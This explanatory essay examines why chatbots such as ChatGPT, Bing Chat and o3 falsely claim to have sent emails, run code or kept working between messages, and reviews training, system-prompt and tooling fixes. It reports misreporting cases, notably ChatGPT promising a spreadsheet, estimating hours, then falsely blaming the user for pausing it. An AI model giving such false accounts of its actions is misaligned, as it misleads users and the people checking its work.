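Schulman later told the podcaster Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to be able to send an email or call an Uber. He said the model "would try to play the assistant" and would report having sent the email. His team added a small number of examples to the rest of the training data, about 30 as he remembered it, in which the model explained that it lacked an ability. He said this generalised well to abilities that the examples did not mention.

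His description combines several of the explanations. He had just told Patel that pretraining teaches a model to imitate the web and that the model can take on many personas. Later training narrows these personas to one, a helpful assistant. A human assistant can send an email, so a model that has learned this role too literally will claim to have sent one.

The generalisation is the most informative detail, because thirty examples could not have listed everything ChatGPT was unable to do. If they worked as Schulman remembered, the model must already have learned enough about computer programs and physical tasks to extend the pattern to other tasks. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' later finding that models could often identify infeasible tasks when asked. On this reading, early ChatGPT had much of the relevant information but did not use it when it wrote as an assistant.

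The model may instead have learned a crude habit of denying abilities, whether or not it had them. Sparrow's refusal to write a rhyming poem shows what such a habit can look like. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have needed to test ChatGPT on tasks it could do as well as tasks it couldn't, and Schulman did not mention such a comparison.

His account is also from memory and includes no transcripts or success rates. The public version of ChatGPT still invented the contents of links and claimed to have checked databases. Either the examples had no effect in those cases, or their effect weakened as OpenAI updated the model.

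### Which explanations can be true together

The four explanations answer partly different questions, so they can all be correct. Imitation explains where a sentence like "I've sent it" comes from. Persona play explains why the model produces it in one conversation and a spy story in another. The training signal explains why further training might fail to remove the sentence or make it more common, and missing self-knowledge explains why the model cannot reliably reject it.

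The simplest explanation for claims about ordinary errands is that the model imitated human writing and training did not fully correct this. Persona play adds little here, because a helpful assistant and a person who sends emails would write much the same things. It is much more useful for explaining the webcam story and Roose's conversation. Missing self-knowledge is most convincing as an explanation for the claims about Bard's training data and the students' essays, because the model had no obvious human answer to imitate and no records to consult.

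None of the explanations makes false claims inevitable. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* reports that when a reviewer asked Gemini, a later Google chatbot, to send an email, it replied that it could not send messages or access the reviewer's accounts to do so. Gemini also generates text by prediction, so prediction alone can't explain why the earlier chatbots made false claims and Gemini, in this case, did not.

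The evidence from 2022 and 2023 is not enough to measure how much each cause contributed, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Google never released the models behind these products or the full data used to train them. Researchers with access could give the same email requests to a model before and after fine-tuning to see whether the training increased false claims. They could then change one line of the prompt at a time. If describing the speaker as a text-only program worked better than listing the missing tools, that would be evidence for persona play over missing self-knowledge. To test imitation directly, they would have to train a new model on text without people's reports of sending emails, which would be far more expensive.

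### Hallucination, lying and role play

The usual words for this behaviour each suggest an untested explanation. "Hallucination" suggests a mind that normally perceives the world and has briefly gone wrong, but a chatbot without an email tool perceives no outbox even when its answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues used the word but noted that the behaviour differs fundamentally from the human experience. "Confabulation" comes from psychiatry and suggests a gap in a memory, but ChatGPT never had a memory of sending anything.

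Lying normally requires knowing the truth and intending to mislead. Willison wrote in March 2023 that a language model has no motivation to lie or to tell the truth, but two weeks later he argued for telling the public that ChatGPT lies. He summarised the argument in *Misconceptions about large language models*, saying that helping people understand the danger mattered more than finding the most precise term. A warning that ChatGPT will lie is short and memorable, but it may lead people to look for a motive, or to expect a truthful answer if they ask firmly enough, as Steven Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT whether its cases were fake.

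Shanahan and colleagues chose the term "role play" because it avoids attributing beliefs to the model. They wrote that there is no "true authentic voice" behind the characters, although the term can suggest a performer who steps out of the part when the scene is over. They also warned that the term should not reassure anyone once a chatbot has working tools, because a program with access to a bank account can transfer real money while playing a part.

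## What developers tried, and whether the claims stopped

Developers dealt with impossible-action claims mainly by warning users, adding instructions to the system prompt, changing the training and supplying the missing tool. Microsoft also capped the length of conversations, but to curb strange behaviour in general. By mid-2026, ChatGPT could set reminders and send email, so two of the best-known false claims could be true. But it still promised work that it could not do.

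| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | What the user expects | The chatbot still makes the claim | Weak: Riehl received a correct warning and was still unsure |
| System prompt | The text the model continues from | The rest of the conversation can outweigh it | Mixed: Bing Chat could repeat its limits but still offered to email a file |
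| Training | How likely the model is to make the claim | The model may also deny things it can do | Promising but thin: Schulman's recollection of about 30 examples |
| New tool | Whether the claim can be true | Other actions, and users without the tool | Strong for the action itself: reminders and emails arrived |

### Warnings about answers, not errands

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". A general warning is easy to add and covers mistakes that nobody has discovered yet, but it leaves users to work out which replies are wrong. Because this one referred only to answers, a user who had read it could easily doubt a reply about medicine but still believe a promise to email a file on Thursday.

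OpenAI's later advice has much the same gap. The October 2026 version of its help page on whether ChatGPT tells the truth gives wrong dates, invented quotations and overconfident answers as examples of hallucination, but does not mention ChatGPT promising files that never arrive or work that never starts.

Frederick Riehl's conversation showed that even a specific warning may not be enough. But cases like his can't show how often warnings work, because a user who reads a warning and ignores a false promise has no reason to complain on a forum.

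### An instruction not to promise later delivery

Users have published what appear to be copies of ChatGPT's recent system prompts. One from August 2025 includes a "critical requirement" stating that ChatGPT cannot work in the background and deliver the result later, and forbidding it to tell users to wait or to estimate how long future work will take. A later copy contains the same requirement. The copies are unofficial, but ChatGPT is unlikely to have invented the same wording twice, months apart.

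This instruction is more precise than Microsoft's rule about email, which only stopped Bing Chat from suggesting that the user ask for an email. It gives the model the relevant fact and forbids the sentences that would mislead the user, though this only makes those sentences less likely.

Developers also have to update a system prompt when the product changes. By August 2025, some subscribers could already schedule requests for ChatGPT to run later, so a statement that it could not deliver anything later was too broad for them.

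According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a developer's software can ask OpenAI to run a request in the background and then check back for the result, which OpenAI stores for about ten minutes. "I'm still working on it" could therefore be true in a developer's application and false in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, even with the same model. A system prompt is a good place to explain the difference because developers can write a separate one for each product.

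### Training models to admit what they can't do

John Schulman's recollection of early ChatGPT is the most direct evidence that training can reduce these claims. OpenAI has since published the standards it trains its models to follow. The October 2025 version of these standards, the *Model Spec*, requires a model to be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". If the model can't follow an instruction, it should explain this and then do whatever it can.

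In one of the document's examples, a file is too long to rewrite in a single reply. The model should explain the limit, rewrite the first part and offer to continue, rather than refuse the whole task or produce a shortened version. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells its models to take on laborious tasks "without complaint or hesitation". A model could follow both instructions by starting at once and being honest about how much fits in one reply. But if it learns to take on tasks better than it learns to explain its limits, it may accept a job that it can't finish.

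OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The addition shows that OpenAI still thought the subject needed spelling out, but it is not evidence of how the company's models behave. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI had described the *Model Spec* as partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today".

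Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took a different approach to training. A Claude model uses a set of written principles to criticise and revise its own replies during training, so Anthropic does not rely only on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). The 2023 version was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

This method could help with false claims of action that human raters overlook. If one of the principles were that a chatbot should not claim to have done things outside the conversation, the model could find "I've emailed your report" in its own draft during training and remove it without anyone checking whether the email was sent. But, like DeepMind's rule for Sparrow, that principle would also forbid true claims. To apply a better principle, such as claiming only actions that happened, the model would need a record of what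 its tools had done.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a longer document, in which it argued that a model should be able to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". That would avoid the trouble with a fixed ban on claims of action, but a broad principle is harder to test because it is less clear how to count a chatbot's failures of good judgement than its claims to have sent an email.

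Training cannot tell a model which account it is serving. Suppose that 30% of the people who ask a chatbot to send an email have an account that allows it. A model trained to give everyone the same answer would be wrong for 30% of them if it said no and 70% if it said yes. To be right for everyone, the model needs the developer to supply a current list of its tools, which training can teach it to rely on.

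### Reminders and emails that did arrive

On 14 January 2025, OpenAI introduced a test version of a scheduled tasks feature for paying subscribers. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gains Support for Reminders and Tasks* reported that users could ask for a one-time reminder or a recurring task, such as a weekly news briefing. They first had to select a version of the model called "4o with scheduled tasks". With a different model selected, ChatGPT might therefore still have promised a subscriber something it could not do.

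Willison tried the feature the next day, and his reminder arrived by email. GPT-3 had once generated a promise to send a reminder, but it had no software to send one. ChatGPT now had separate software that stored the request and ran it at the chosen time, so the model did not have to retain anything or keep running between messages.

Willison also found that OpenAI described the new tool in the system prompt, so the model received the ability and a description of it at the same time. If false promises of reminders became less common after January 2025, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the description.

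ChatGPT gained the ability to send email from a chat in 2026. In an article online by 10 June, Graham Barlow, TechRadar's senior editor for AI, described asking it to write a message and send it to his work address. ChatGPT explained what it was about to do and showed a box with the options "Allow" and "Deny". Barlow opened the details, read the exact message and clicked "Allow", and the email arrived within seconds.

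The confirmation box let Barlow correct or cancel the email before it was sent. He described one successful test, which shows that "I've sent it" could now be true, but not how reliable the feature was.

A claim to have sent an email could still be false for many users. The email feature worked only on the web, not in the phone app, and only for people on certain paid plans who had connected a Gmail or Outlook account.

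ChatGPT also could not send attachments, so the new tool would not have delivered bwardmaf's presentation. But when Barlow tried to include a file, ChatGPT correctly told him it could not send one.

### Waiting a day for a spreadsheet

Barlow had a much worse experience with a longer task, which he described in TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* (undated, but online by mid-April 2026). He wanted to turn nine photographs of printed tables into a spreadsheet. The tables listed early British black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, with about 250 entries in total.

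ChatGPT mentioned that Google Docs could extract the text but strongly recommended that ChatGPT do the work itself, in stages. It said its next message would contain a download link. An hour later nothing had arrived, so Barlow asked how much longer it would take. ChatGPT answered, "About 2–3 hours." When he returned the next day, there was still no spreadsheet.

ChatGPT then admitted that it could not keep working after a reply had ended, but added that Barlow's question about the time had "paused the build rather than letting it continue". This was also false, because there was no build to pause, and it implied that Barlow had caused the delay. After more failed attempts, ChatGPT finally admitted that it could not do hours of work between messages and should have told him so earlier.

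If the published instruction about background work was in ChatGPT's system prompt that day, ChatGPT broke it by estimating two to three hours and followed it only after Barlow had lost a day. Barlow did not say which model he was using, so the instruction may not have applied. ChatGPT's eventual admission closely resembles the instruction, much as Bing Chat had once repeated a limit from its own prompt.

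Barlow suspected that ChatGPT's "built-in urge to be helpful" was to blame. That would fit the explanation that training rewards pleasing replies, but the time estimate also fits imitation, and one conversation isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Two to three hours for 250 entries is about 30 to 45 seconds each, which is a reasonable speed for a person copying names and dates by hand but is unrelated to how long a language model takes to write a table.

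In the end, ChatGPT transcribed one page at a time, and Barlow uploaded the resulting files to Google Sheets himself. This solution was similar to the long-file example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. At least part of the task had been possible from the start, and the false promise delayed this solution.

OpenAI was already researching ways to get models to admit such failures. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. Such a report could have helped Barlow if it had come with the first promise and been more accurate than ChatGPT's first admission, which contained a new false claim.

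### A similar claim from o3

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 made similar claims, but the causes may differ. Unlike them, o3 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in hidden text before answering, and this training may have encouraged false claims. To show a common cause, researchers would need to change the suspected cause in both kinds of model and find that the false claims changed in both.

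### What the 2026 measurements can show

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well OpenAI's models followed the *Model Spec*. They used OpenAI's models to help write 596 short test conversations covering 225 specific points in the document. Another model graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and Guo and Wolfe counted a reply as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

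| Model | Share of replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe reported that the GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4o, both overall and in honesty and transparency. They expected some improvement simply because OpenAI had changed the document since it trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it also graded the replies, including its own. The researchers checked their grading instructions against human judgements, which makes a large bias less likely but does not rule one out.

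The scores provide little evidence about impossible-action claims in particular. With an average of fewer than three conversations per point, one reply could greatly change the result for any single rule. Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday requests and left longer conversations and tool use for later versions. But Barlow's problem developed over several messages, and part of it was ChatGPT's failure to recognise what it could do after a reply ended.

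In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested how models report failed tools and found that newer models could still report success without evidence. Nobody ran the same test on the chatbots of 2023, so the results don't show whether newer models did this more or less often. The models tested also had tools, whereas the early ChatGPT had none.

### Can users trust the confirmation?

In a help page current in June 2026, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might respond as if it were checking its own systems, for example by mentioning an error it was "seeing". The page advised users to try an action directly, but this test depends on ChatGPT's own report of the result. In OpenAI's example, the user asks ChatGPT to save a note to memory, a feature that carries information between conversations. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT will confirm that it has saved the note if memory is available and tell the user if it is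 not.

A real attempt can produce a result, but the model still writes the text confirming it. The advice works only if ChatGPT reliably bases that text on what the tool did, which is what a doubtful user needs to find out.

OpenAI also suggested a remedy for when ChatGPT wrongly states that a feature is unavailable. The user can type "Forget all previous context" and "You now have access to memory." This may correct a false denial, but it could also cause a false claim. If memory is switched off, the second statement is untrue, and a likely reply is a false confirmation that the note is saved. Telling a model to forget the conversation also does not normally remove the earlier messages from its input. OpenAI's other suggestion, starting a new chat, is safer because it leaves those messages out.

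A new chat is also a better test of whether ChatGPT saved the note, because the user can ask for the contents without repeating any of them. If the note gives a bicycle lock's code as 4471 and ChatGPT supplies that number in a new chat, it almost certainly saved the note.
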